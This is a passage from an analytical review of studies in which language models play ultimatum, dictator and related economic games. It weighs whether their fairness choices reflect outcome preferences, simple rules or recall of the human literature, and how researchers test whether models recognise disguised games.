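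The memory explanation also fits poorly with the results from the textbook game. A model that had learned from the literature that people refuse offers below 30% should apply this to the game the literature describes, but Qwen3-32B showed no such threshold there. The explanation could still be true if paying for rejection drew the model's attention to refusing as a serious option, and the model then supplied the most familiar number. But the model would then have to recall the threshold in the unfamiliar game and not in the familiar one.

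The preference explanation is not much more secure. A β of 0.2 with an α of 0 breaks the usual assumption that α is at least as large as β. These values also don't explain why Qwen3-32B offers 49 points as a proposer, since a player with β below 0.5 would keep as much as possible. The near-equal offers would have to come from fear of rejection or from a separate rule about splitting. Two thresholds are also easy to fit with two adjustable numbers, α and β.

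### What the calculation implies for the other models

In the altered game, a responder who dislikes inequality can have the same acceptance threshold as a selfish one. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the inequity-averse responder's threshold rises from 25 in the textbook game to (30 + 50) / 2 = 40 in the altered game, where a selfish responder also accepts from 40. R1-Distill's cut-off between 37 and 40 is consistent with both. Only its answers in the textbook game could distinguish them, because a selfish responder would accept 10 there and an inequity-averse one would refuse it.

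Stopping short of 40 is not necessarily a mistake either. Qwen3-14B's highest rejected offer rose from 25 to 33. A responder with α = 0.6 and β = 0.5 has thresholds of about 27 and 36, which reproduce the model's choices at every offer on the schedule. For Qwen2.5-7B, α = 1.2 and β = 0.4 give thresholds of about 35 and 42, which also match its choices. Both pairs of values satisfy the assumption that α is at least as large as β.

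The formula's acceptance threshold rises by 40(1 − β) / (1 + 2α) between the two games. This is positive for any β below 1, so under the formula, paying the responder to reject can never make her accept a lower offer. The falls in Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B therefore contradict the formula. Qwen3-8B always accepted, which fits only if β is at least 0.75, but a proposer who dislikes being ahead that much would offer half, not 22 points.

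Bin Tareaf accepts a threshold as a sign of a preference over outcomes only if it shifts when the payoffs do, and he finds only one model that passes this test. The test is sound, but on his own figures four models (R1-Distill, Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B) behaved in a way consistent with fixed preferences over both players' payoffs. They may not have such preferences, but a threshold below 40 cannot rule them out.

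A rejection threshold also gives only a rough estimate of α. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates α from the lowest offer that a model accepts more than half the time, in textbook games with pies of 2 to 10 and whole-number offers. If a model rejects 2 out of 10 and accepts 3, α can be anything from about 0.33 to 0.75. The textbook game cannot measure β, because a responder never finishes ahead after an unfair offer.

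Another pair of altered games could distinguish between the explanations of Qwen3-32B's behaviour. The entries below are the smallest offers each kind of responder would accept.

| Payoffs after rejection | Selfish | α = 0, β = 0.2 | Values the proposer's points at 12% | Remembered human threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both get 0 (textbook) | any | any | any | about 30 |
| Responder 40, proposer 0 | 40 | 32 | 32 | about 30 |
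| Responder 20, proposer 0 | 20 | 16 | 9 | about 30 |
| Both get 40 | 40 | 40 | 37 | about 30 |

If rejection is worth 20 points, an offer of 25 is enough to reveal a remembered threshold, because only a responder using one refuses it. If both players get 40 after a rejection, refusing no longer creates inequality, so the responder who dislikes being ahead raises her threshold from 32 to 40, while the generous one raises hers only to about 37. These games change only two numbers in the rules and need no new story.

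### Feelings, costs and larger models

Some models' rejection rates also change when the payoffs stay the same. *Sparks of Rationality* used earlier text to put models into an emotional state, then asked them to accept or reject unfair offers. Most models rejected more often after sadness or disgust than in the neutral condition, as people do. A preference over outcomes could explain this only if it depended on mood. The paper suggests a simpler possibility, that the models had learned of these well-known effects from their training data.

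*Outraged AI* (2025) changed the cost of enforcing fairness instead. A model observed one player divide 30 points with another, who had to accept. The model could then punish the divider at a cost that varied randomly from 0 to 9 points over 60 rounds. The paper concludes that models put emotion ahead of cost when they enforce fairness, which suggests that their punishments respond only weakly to incentives. But the model is an observer in this game, not a victim, and cannot gain by punishing. The game is therefore a weaker test of whether a model computes its best response than an ultimatum game in which the model gains by refusing a bad offer.

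The evidence on altered ultimatum games comes from one single-author preprint, and no independent analyst has checked its code. Bin Tareaf has released the data. He also deposited an analysis plan about three hours before the first run, but its rules for separating memory from calculation covered only other games. He gives no human results for the altered game, so the audit can't show how far people would move their thresholds if rejection paid 40.

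None of the twelve is a frontier model. The apparent advantage of reasoning comes entirely from R1-Distill, which differs from the others in more than its reasoning training. The Qwen3 models can reason before answering, but Bin Tareaf kept this mode off. Running the same schedule with the mode on and off would show whether reasoning changes the threshold within one model.

No comparable test of a frontier model appears to have been published, and recent work tends to keep the textbook payoffs. *BehaviorBench* (2026) asks the responder for a minimum amount in nearly the same words that Wang and colleagues used a year earlier. The prompt in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) names the ultimatum game twice before stating the offer. But it gives the responder a specific offer and a list of payoffs, ending with 0 tokens for both players after a rejection. Changing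 the responder's 0 to 40 would turn it into the altered game.

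## What happens when endowments, stakes and roles are unusual?

Giving the recipient some money before the game begins is a simpler way to make the familiar answer a poor one than paying a responder to reject. Suppose a dictator has $100 to divide and the recipient already holds $60. If the dictator splits the $100 equally, she ends up with $50 and the recipient with $110. To leave both of them with $80, she has to give only $20.

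Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a dictator who gives g dollars, up to 20, is 40 − 2g ahead, so the outcome is worth

100 − g − β(40 − 2g)

As in the textbook game, she gives something only if β is above 0.5. She then gives exactly $20, because a larger gift would leave her with less than the other player.

A model that recalls the equal split and a model that applies "split equally" to the pie both give $50. The test can therefore separate the outcome-preference account from the other two, but not those two from each other. It is a changed-payoff version, since every outcome now leaves the recipient $60 richer.

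Testing only one starting amount for the recipient is not enough, because a model might give $20 to a recipient who starts with $60 for some reason other than equalizing final holdings. If the model has $100 to divide and the recipient starts with h dollars, equal final holdings require a gift of (100 − h)/2, so the gift should fall by 50 cents for every extra dollar the recipient starts with. A model that considers only how to divide the $100 gives the same amount whatever the recipient starts with.

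### A pie that cannot be halved, or that is worth more to one player

If the pie is five concert tickets, each worth $20 to either player, giving two leaves the dictator with $60 and the recipient with $40, and giving three reverses those amounts. An inequity-averse dictator with β above 0.5 gives two. She doesn't give a third as long as α is at least as large as β, because that would cost her $20 and turn her $20 lead into a $20 deficit. A model that follows the rule "split equally" might give two or three, because the rule doesn't distinguish between them. Recall gives an even less definite prediction, since an equal split is impossible and the human average of 28% is closest to one ticket.

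A good can also be worth more to one player than to the other. If a token is worth $1 to the dictator and $4 to the recipient, giving it away has the same effect as giving $1 that is quadrupled on transfer. The table gives the predicted gift out of 100 for four kinds of dictator. The last kind values both players' money, but values each extra dollar less the more its owner has. In this example, that dictator maximises the product of the two final amounts.

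| Version | Splits the pie | Equalises final holdings | Maximises the total | Maximises the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 50 | 50 | any amount | 50 |
| Recipient already holds 60 | 50 | 20 | any amount | 20 |
| Dictator already holds 60 | 50 | 80 | any amount | 80 |
| Each unit is worth 4 to the recipient | 50 | 20 | 100 | 50 |
| Each unit is worth 0.25 to the recipient | 50 | 80 | 0 | 50 |

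Dodivers and Rafaï (2025), in *Uncovering the Fairness of AI*, used multipliers of this kind to distinguish between inequality aversion, altruism and a focal point (an answer that stands out) as explanations of giving. They conclude that ChatGPT-3.5's gifts reflect a focal point and that altruism explains ChatGPT-4o's choices better than inequality aversion does.

However, varying the multiplier alone can't show that a model gives 50 because it is a focal point. A dictator who cares about both players' outcomes and maximises the product of their payoffs also gives 50 whatever the multiplier. Giving the recipient $60 in advance would distinguish the two explanations, because this dictator would then give 20, while a model drawn to the midpoint would still give 50.

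### Does a model offer more when the other player can refuse?

Comparing the dictator and ultimatum games tests whether a model's offers account for the responder's power to reject them. A dictator's gift is final, so she can choose the one she values most, while a proposer also has to consider each offer's chance of acceptance, as in Hoffman and colleagues' formula.

A proposer can't do better by offering less than she would give as a dictator, because the smaller offer is worth no more to her and is no more likely to be accepted. This holds whether she is selfish, inequity-averse or altruistic, as long as she thinks larger offers are at least as likely to be accepted. If she does offer less, she either lacks a single stable preference over outcomes or has misunderstood one of the games. Offering the same amount is weaker evidence of either problem, because a dictator who already gives half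 has little reason to offer more.

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) ran this comparison on ten models. They adapted an experiment that Andersen and colleagues ran in villages in Northeast India, where the amount to be split ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or roughly 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. Polachek and colleagues added a 200,000-rupee condition, told the model that it had either 0 or 493 rupees before the game, and queried each model 150 times in every condition.

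The figures below average their results over the five stakes, counting each stake equally.

| Model | Given as dictator | Offered as proposer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% |
| Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% |

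(Two of the names are uncertain. The paper's list of model identifiers has GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 where its text has GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1.)

Only the first five models offered more as proposers than they gave as dictators. Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five failed to distinguish a game with a veto from one without. But a model that overlooked the veto should give about the same amount in both games, and GPT-4's offer as proposer was less than half of what it gave as dictator.

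Another possible explanation is the wording of the prompts. Andersen and colleagues had worded their instructions to encourage low offers, and Polachek and colleagues kept that wording. The dictator prompt says that giving the minimum leaves the proposer with the most money. The ultimatum prompt says the same at greater length. It also mentions the veto but dismisses it, stating twice that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer. GPT-4 may have followed the longer argument more closely than the shorter one. Removing the advice from both prompts would give a cleaner test.

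The stake matters as well. With a pie of 2,000 rupees, Sonnet 4.5 gave 20% as a dictator and offered 40% as a proposer, so it would have passed if the researchers had used only that amount. Passing doesn't prove that a model reasoned that a low offer might be rejected. People also offer more in the ultimatum game than they give in the dictator game, so a model could reproduce the gap by recalling the human averages.

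### Larger pies and richer proposers

A larger pie doesn't change the game's structure and shouldn't change the share that a Fehr–Schmidt player offers. In the Indian experiment, however, people's average offer fell from 24% of a 20-rupee pie to 12% of a 20,000-rupee pie.

Among the ten models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a smaller share each time the pie grew, going from 5.9% to nothing. Polachek and colleagues take this as a sign that it can weigh the value of the stakes. But part of the decline could be arithmetic, because its average offer from the smallest pie, 20 rupees, was only about 1.2 rupees, and the same amount is a smaller share of a larger pie. Kimi K1.5, for example, offered exactly 1 rupee every time from the 20-rupee pie and an average of 1 rupee from the 200-rupee pie, so its share fell from 5% to 0.5%.

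The shares other models gave rose and fell across stakes for no obvious reason. As a dictator, GPT-5.1 gave 46% of 20 rupees, 13% of 2,000 and 47% of 200,000. As a proposer, Opus 4.1 offered 37% of 200 rupees and 8% of 2,000. A preference that depended on the stakes would have to reverse direction to produce these figures.

Prior wealth lowered ultimatum offers in nine of the ten models. The estimated drop was about 15 percentage points for GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5, 9 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and between 1 and 4 for five others. Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers rose by 1 point. Andersen and colleagues had found no significant effect of wealth in people.

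Inequity aversion predicts the opposite of what most models did. The proposer had 493 rupees, and the prompt didn't mention the responder's wealth. If the responder has nothing, the proposer stays far ahead even after giving away the whole 20-rupee pie, so a strong dislike of being ahead should make her give more. If the responder also has 493 rupees, the two sums cancel and the offer shouldn't change.

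A selfish proposer who already has money may offer less, because losing the pie would hurt her less and she may therefore take a bigger risk of rejection. Comparing dictators with and without the extra 493 rupees would test this, since a dictator's offer can't be rejected, but Polachek and colleagues report the effect of the money only for ultimatum offers. The extra money also changes the final holdings, so the richer version is not structurally identical to the original.

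Repeating one instruction affected offers more than wealth did. The prompts already opened by telling the model to respond as if it were human. When the researchers repeated this just before the answer, without changing any payoffs, offers rose by an estimated 30 percentage points for Kimi K1.5, 21 for Opus 4.1 and 15 for GPT-4. Sonnet 4.5's offers fell instead, to exactly 30% in all 1,500 runs.

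### Playing against a person or another AI

In the University of Chicago working paper *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) also varied the stakes, from $10 to $10,000, and whether each player was a person or an AI. The model advised a user who had money to divide when the proposer was a person, and played for itself when the proposer was an AI. For the responder, they used the same setup and asked for the lowest share worth accepting. The prompts explain the rules in ordinary words and never name the game.

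| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Every model offered more on average than it demanded, and the models that offered more tended to demand more. That could reflect a single attitude to fairness across both roles, but six models are too few to tell. The averages also combine widely varying results. For example, Llama 3.3 70B offered about 72 percentage points less when it advised a user than when it played for itself.

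A tenfold increase in the pie lowered the average offer by 5 to 13 points in four models. It didn't change GPT-5 mini's offer and raised Gemma's by about 6 points. These results are closer to the human pattern than those from the Indian instructions, although the two sets of models don't overlap.

Describing the opponent as an AI doesn't change the options or the stated payoffs, but it can change what a proposer expects the opponent to accept, or whether the proposer thinks money is useful to it. Calling the opponent a friend can have similar effects. Asking the model to advise a user is a bigger change, because it adds a person who receives the money and whose interests the model has to represent.

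DeepSeek's model recommended offers that it would have refused itself. Araujo and Uhlig's regressions imply that it told users to offer an AI opponent about 10% of the pie at every stake. When it was the AI facing a human proposer, it demanded between 13% and 27%, depending on the stake. Its preferences weren't necessarily inconsistent, since it may have expected other AIs to accept less than it did.

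The most generous offers are difficult to explain as fairness of any kind. Llama 3.3 offered about 92% of $10 to another AI, although it would have accepted about 2% in that AI's position. In a revised version of the paper, Araujo and Uhlig attribute such offers to the risk of rejection, which often comes up in the models' written reasons. But a proposer who offers 92% keeps only 8%, so an equal split would earn more on average unless its chance of acceptance was below about 17%, which would be a very odd assumption about the opponent.

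### Does one fairness preference govern both roles?

If a model has a single attitude to unequal outcomes, its offers and refusals should be related. *LLM economicus?* (2024) estimates α (dislike of being behind) and β (dislike of being ahead) for each model from its play in both roles of the ultimatum game, using 56 settings with 100 answers each. β is harder to estimate because a proposer may offer more than the minimum either from dislike of being ahead or to avoid a refusal. A dictator's gift is a better guide to β because the recipient cannot refuse it.

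In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) kept the game fixed and changed the player's personality. They gave 17 small open-weight models a personality description at one of five levels, from a lowest level that rarely harms others and puts fairness before gain to a highest level that ruthlessly pursues its own interests. Proposers chose between splitting €40 equally and keeping €32, which left €8 for the responder. Responders always faced the €8 offer.

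Fair offers fell from 91% at the lowest level of selfishness to 17% at the highest. Responders accepted 80% of offers overall. Their acceptance rate rose from 69% at the lowest level to 92% in the middle, then fell to 75% at the highest.

Ferraz and colleagues conclude that personality prompts change what responders write more than what they choose. The responders' explanations did become more self-interested as the level rose. It is tempting to infer that the models have no common fairness preference, but the Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts much the same asymmetry. Take a player with α = β = 0.2 who thinks that an €8 offer has a 70% chance of acceptance. Making that offer is worth

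0.7 × (32 − 0.2 × 24) = 19.04

which is less than the €20 she gets from an equal split, so she offers half. As a responder, she values accepting €8 at 8 − 0.2 × 24 = 3.2, which is better than nothing, so she accepts. A selfish player with the same expectation values the unequal offer at 0.7 × 32 = 22.4 and makes it. As a responder, she accepts too. The two players behave differently as proposers and identically as responders, because only an α above one third makes anyone refuse €8.

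A range of offers would have shown whether personality moved the acceptance threshold. With a single offer of €8, even a large shift goes undetected unless the threshold crosses €8. The personality descriptions also give responders mixed guidance, since refusing upholds fairness but costs the other player €32.

The individual models were also less steady than the pooled 80% acceptance rate. Five accepted at every level of selfishness, while one accepted only 20% of the time overall. In some models, acceptance fell sharply as the description became more selfish. Ferraz and colleagues then gave five models stronger descriptions that spelled out what the character implied for each role, telling selfish responders, for instance, that €8 is better than €0. The average correlation between selfishness and acceptance rose from −0.29 to +0.46. Responders can therefore change their choices when the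 prompt explains how the character bears on the decision, but such a prompt nearly dictates the answer.

They also tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 on a smaller scale. Both models always offered half at the two lowest levels and never at the other three, and GPT-5.1 accepted every offer. The comparison with people is less useful, because the article describes selfish people as more willing to accept unfair offers in one passage and less willing in another.

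Evidence from a model's internal activity suggests that the roles are linked. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pairs of dictator prompts that differed only in the word "generous" or "selfish". The model gave 49% on average when the prompt said "generous" and 22% when it said "selfish". The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler components, to find the components that differed between the two prompts. They combined these into a direction in the model's activity that leads from selfish to generous choices, and they could add or subtract this direction while the model answered a neutral prompt.

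The direction came entirely from the dictator game, but it also changed how the model played other games. In the ultimatum game, adding it raised the model's offers and the smallest offer the model would accept, and subtracting it lowered both. In the trust game, the model sent 16% of its money normally, 43% when the researchers added the direction, and 3% when they subtracted it.

A responder who became more generous to the proposer would accept less, so the higher threshold suggests something closer to a standard of equal shares. It is unclear what kind of standard, since some of the components promote words such as "split" and "equal", while others promote "zero" and "minimal". A direction that only pushed answers towards half would also raise gifts, offers and thresholds. Zhang and colleagues showed that the direction hardly affected answers to three arithmetic puzzles, which rules out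 a general tendency to give larger numbers, but those answers weren't shares of anything. They also found that it raised giving both when transfers lost three-quarters of their value and when they quadrupled. A stricter test would be to give the recipient $60 beforehand and check whether the direction moves the gift towards $20, which would equalize the players' totals, or towards $50, which is half the stake.

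None of these experiments changed the order in which the prompt introduces the players. A researcher could describe the responder's decision before the proposer's offer, and the game would remain structurally identical as long as the text made clear that the offer is made first. A model that relied on the usual opening of a textbook description might answer differently, and the test would be easy to add.

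### Dividing money between other people

If the model divides $100 between two strangers and gets nothing itself, it is playing a different game, with an extra person and no gain of its own to consider. The multiplayer Fehr–Schmidt formula gives no reason to prefer one division over another, because the model is behind the two strangers by a combined $100 however it splits the money. An equal split must come from a rule, or from a concern about inequality between other people that the formula leaves out.

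Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, had models allocate goods and money among other people. Their problems resemble the example of the recipient who already holds $60. Suppose two people each value a bicycle at $60 and there is also $100 to share. If one gets the bicycle and they split the money equally, their shares are worth $110 and $50. Giving $20 to the person with the bicycle and $80 to the other makes both shares worth $80.

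When everyone valued the goods identically, all the models except GPT-4o divided the money equally, leaving some people better off than others. This fits the rule "split the money equally" and is evidence against a preference for equal outcomes in those models. GPT-4o often found the one allocation that equalised value, left nobody envious and wasted no money. Gemini 1.5 Pro more often avoided envy by discarding some of the money.

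A third person who divides money can also take into account how the others got it. People give less as dictators when they have earned their role, but this is hard to interpret because dictators have their own interest in the outcome. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025), a study of MBA students, avoids this problem by using a spectator who has no stake. Two workers compete for a fixed prize, and the spectator decides how much of the winner's earnings to move to the loser. The researchers vary z, the probability that chance rather than performance decided the outcome.

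A spectator who cares only about final amounts makes the same transfer at every z, while one who rewards performance transfers more as z rises. If the prize is $100 and chance picks either worker with equal probability, the winner is the better performer with probability 1 − z/2. A spectator who pays each worker in proportion to the chance that he performed better transfers nothing when z is 0, $25 when it is 0.5 and $50 when it is 1.

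No published experiment appears to have given this design to a language model. Doing so would be useful because the rule "split equally" and a preference for equal outcomes both predict a transfer of $50 at every value of z. A model whose transfers rose steadily with z would be using information about how the workers got the money, which neither account includes.

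## Do models recognise a disguised game, and does that explain their choices?

A model may recognise a game even when the prompt leaves out its name. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, called the two actions "blue" and "yellow" so that five small models would not identify the game. But their prompt described a "repeated two-option game" and listed every payoff, which is enough to identify a prisoner's dilemma. They don't describe any check of whether the models recognised it.

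Checking whether a model recognises the game matters most for the recall account, because a model can't recall the result of an experiment it hasn't recognised. But recognising the game doesn't prove that the model is recalling the result. An economist, for example, can recognise the ultimatum game and still decide for herself what to offer.

### Ways to measure recognition

In a recognition probe, the researcher shows a model the instructions outside the game session and asks whether it can name the experiment. The wording of the question matters a great deal. In the kiln story, one workshop proposes a schedule and the other signs or refuses. A model asked "What is happening here?" can simply talk about pottery. Asking "Does this remind you of a theory in social science?" reveals that there is something to find, and in which field. Asking "Is this the ultimatum game?" names the game, and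 models often agree with what a user suggests.

A leading question can prompt a model to name a game it had not recognised in the story. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by asking the same question about stories that contain no such game. Suppose a model names the ultimatum game for 90% of kiln stories, but also for 60% of stories in which the workshops draw lots for the days. Much of the 90% is then due to the question. An open question can miss recognition, because a model that could name the game may describe the pottery instead if it isn't asked about game theory.

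It also matters when the model is asked to name the game. Asking in a separate session shows whether the model can name the game, but not whether it recognised the game when it chose. Asking before the choice would suggest the game to the model. Asking afterwards in the same session lets the model see its own choice, so it may name the ultimatum game to explain an offer it made for some other reason.

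Instead of asking the model whether it recognises the game, researchers can search its written reasoning for the game's name. A model that names the game has clearly recognised it, but this may not have affected its choice, as seemed to be the case in Robinson and Burden's experiment. If the name doesn't appear, the model may still have recognised the game, because it need not write down everything that influences its answer. Some prompts tell the model to give only an amount, which leaves no reasoning to search.

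In priming, the researcher deliberately names the game in the prompt and checks whether the model's choices change. This tests how recognition affects choices, whereas the other methods test only whether recognition occurs.

### How often current models identify these games

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audits simulations in which language models stand in for groups of people, and includes a recognition test that covers 576 studies in its September 2026 version. The researchers gave the instructions from these studies to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, and asked each model to infer what the study simulated and what outcome to expect. Three language models then judged the answers, counting an answer as right only if it both named the phenomenon and explained how it works.

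| Kind of study | Share of cases in which the model identified the experiment |
|---|---|
| Dividing a sum, including dictator and ultimatum games | 95% |
| Public goods and shared resources | 91% |
| Cooperation, reciprocity and trust | 77% |
| Negotiation | 54% |
| All 576 studies | 65% |

The published percentages for the first row imply that the researchers could score 14 studies. Six models judged each study, and they failed to identify the experiment in only 4 of the 84 cases.

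The question was leading because it presupposed a simulation with an expected outcome. The figures also describe prompts as researchers wrote them, not stories built to hide a game. Some prompts hide very little. The system message in *BehaviorBench*, for example, reads "You are a player who is playing an economics game." So the 95% shows that current models see through the usual wordings, but not whether they would recognise the game in the kiln story. The figure for negotiation may be lower because richer settings hide the experiment better, or because many negotiation studies have no famous experiment behind them for a model to name.

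In an earlier pilot with 39 papers and older models such as GPT-4o, the recognition rate was 50.8%. The rate later rose to 65.2%, which *The PIMMUR Principles* attributes to more capable models. That is plausible, but the pilot used a different set of papers, which could account for part of the rise. Running the older models on the new set would show how much of the rise is due to the models.

### The dispute over a coordination game

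In 2025, two groups of researchers disagreed about what a recognition probe can show. The experiment they disagreed about was a naming game in which a program repeatedly paired language models from a population, and each model in a pair picked a symbol from the same list. Both gained 100 points if the symbols matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each model saw only its own past rounds, yet the whole population came to use one symbol. The experimenters described this as a social convention that had emerged spontaneously.

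Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models might have already learned how such games end. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled "any existing model or theory in social science", what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted the convergence.

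Barrie and Törnberg concluded that nobody could use the models' behaviour to tell whether a population had worked out a convention or was acting out what it had read about conventions, because both would produce the same data. They also doubted that disguise would help, since a model can still recognise a game's structure when the symbols are replaced with obscure characters. They suggested inventing a completely new game, but it would still have to capture something about human behaviour worth studying.

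Their probe, however, doesn't distinguish remembering a game from working it out. The GPT-4.1 reply they print identifies a coordination game but not the naming game specifically. Any game in which players gain by matching can be called a coordination game, so a model could reason from the payoffs first and recognise the type of game only as a result.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, who had run the original experiment, responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that a model's recognition of a game does not show that recognition drives its choice. A model may be able to name the game and still choose based only on the prompt. They conceded that this is difficult to test conclusively.

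They had stronger arguments about their own experiment. They repeated the probe five times per model with a new final question about whether the opponent was one player or a whole population. In every reply, the model said that the game involved two players. Most of the literature on the naming game concerns populations, so a model that was recalling it should have thought of a population. The models had called sticking to the first successful symbol the best move, but a population that did this would never agree, because different pairs succeed first with different symbols. Small groups of agents that never changed their symbol could also overturn an established convention, which shouldn't happen if the models were following a fixed script.

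These arguments are fairly convincing for the naming game, but they don't apply to fairness games. A model could have learned what people offer and refuse from the literature on the ultimatum game, but it can't have learned which symbol will win a naming game, because the literature on conventions doesn't contain that answer. Flint Ashery and colleagues make the same contrast, and say they chose a coordination game partly to limit the effect of prior knowledge.

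In a footnote, they add that they questioned models about the ultimatum game in early 2024, and most models said they had based their choices on the existing literature. They call these experiments "non-systematic" and don't list the models, prompts or counts. The models are also now more than two years old. This informal observation is a good reason to run a proper test, but it can't support a conclusion about why models split money equally.

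Bin Tareaf's audit also included a naming game, in which he at first mistook an effect of list order for recall of a known outcome. Six of his models reached a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest point his rule could detect. He had kept the early choices for five of them, and in all five, each of the first twenty pairs agreed on the first name in the list. Every agent had seen the ten names in the same order. When he shuffled the list separately for each agent, the same five models needed between 75 and 129 interactions. They still agreed in the end, so they shared some preference for particular names, but the instant agreement had depended on the order of the list.

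### Familiarity with the 11–20 game

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) tested models' familiarity with a game by naming it and asking for the instructions, rather than showing the instructions and asking for the name.

They chose the 11–20 money request game because it is recent and fairly obscure. Each of two players requests a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 more. If you expect the other player to request 20, you should request 19. If you expect her to request 19 for the same reason, you should request 18, and so on. People most often request 17.

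For comparison, Gao and colleagues used the beauty contest, a much more famous game in which players typically try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. They asked each model 100 times to write out the instructions. Accuracy was 75% to 100% for the beauty contest and near zero for the 11–20 game, where only Claude 3 Sonnet ever succeeded (2.9%).

The models' choices showed a similar divide. Earlier studies had found that language models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest. Gao and colleagues ran the 11–20 game 1,000 times with each of eight models, and most models chose 19 or 20 shekels, so they reasoned less deeply than people. Gao and colleagues suggest that human-like play in famous games may come from memory. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two games differ in more than fame. Some models also misread the 11–20 rules as giving the bonus to the player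 who requested one shekel more.

Reciting a game's instructions and recognising the game are different skills. A model might identify the 11–20 game from its rules without being able to reproduce them. It can also recite the ultimatum game perfectly but fail to recognise it in a story about a kiln. The recitation test is therefore best read as a measure of exposure.

Exposure also changes over time, and Gao and colleagues warn that their results could shift once a model has memorised the game or their paper about it. In Bin Tareaf's 2026 audit, Qwen3-32B came close to the published human distribution in this game. It may reason better than the 2024 models, or its training data may contain more about the experiment. Only a new familiarity test could help distinguish these explanations.

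Gao and colleagues also found a reason to distrust what models say about their own choices, including statements like those in the ultimatum footnote. GPT-4 said it asked for 19 because it disliked losses. In another version of the game, every request from 11 to 19 carries the same fixed loss, so someone who dislikes losses should be more willing to ask for less, but GPT-4's choices didn't change.

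### Does recognition change the choice?

Outside the game sessions, Bin Tareaf asked each of the twelve models he tested whether it could name the experiment from its instructions. He reports that recognition did not predict any of his behavioural measures.

This counts against a simple version of the recall account, in which models behave one way if they know the game and another way if they don't. But with only twelve models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If nearly all the models recognised a game, or nearly none did, there would also be little variation in recognition to correlate with their choices. And because the literature contains two answers to the ultimatum game, recognition could lead one model to refuse low offers and another to accept any offer, so it could affect choices without predicting them.

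Priming lets researchers compare sessions within one model, which avoids some of these problems. Bin Tareaf included a condition that named the game in the prompt, but the main text of his article gives no figures for it, so it is unclear whether naming the ultimatum game changed what his models offered or refused.

A small effect of naming would be ambiguous in any case. Suppose a model recognises a disguised dictator game in a share r of its sessions. It gives m₁ on average when it recognises the game and m₀ when it doesn't. If naming the game ensures recognition and does nothing else, it changes the average gift by

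m₁ − [r m₁ + (1 − r) m₀] = (1 − r)(m₁ − m₀)

Suppose a model gives 50 when it recognises the game and 30 when it doesn't. If it recognises the disguised game in 10% of sessions, naming the game raises the average gift by 18. If it does so in 95% of sessions, naming the game raises the average by only 1. With 100 answers per version and a standard deviation of 18, as o1 had in Li and Shirado's dictator game, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5, so the experiment would almost certainly not detect a difference of 1. A researcher might then conclude that recognition has no effect, even though it raises this model's gifts by 20.

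Priming is therefore most informative with stories that a model rarely recognises unaided, and researchers need a probe to find them. They also need a control for the name itself, because telling a model "This is an ultimatum game" may suggest that someone wants the textbook answer, even if the model would otherwise have ignored the connection to the game. Naming a different game in some sessions would show how much any label changes the model's choice.

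Giving a model the published research on a game is a stronger intervention than giving it the game's name. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 access to the original article on the 11–20 game, which reports what people chose. The models' requests moved closer to the human distribution but remained significantly different from it. Published results can evidently influence a model's choices when it has access to the text, but these models did not simply reproduce the article's findings.

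Hiding the theory behind an experiment can also change behaviour. *The PIMMUR Principles* repeated a simulation of social balance, the theory that groups of three settle into patterns such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". In the original version, the agents often cited the theory in their reasoning, and 60.7% of the groups ended up balanced. In a redesigned version that concealed the theory, 34.4% did. The redesign also gave agents more varied profiles and made them learn about each other's relationships through conversation, though conversation alone made little difference. The paper recommends hiding the theory by replacing a choice between a "negative or positive" opinion with an open request, so the answer format may account for part of the drop.

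A model's choices can sometimes show that it is following a familiar script, even when nobody asks whether it recognises the game. People often defect in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because the other player can no longer retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating paid more in every round, which removed any reason to defect at the end. Qwen3-32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Three of the ten models he could test showed the same last-round defection. The payoffs alone can't explain this pattern, though the models may have been following a general rule about last rounds rather than one particular experiment.

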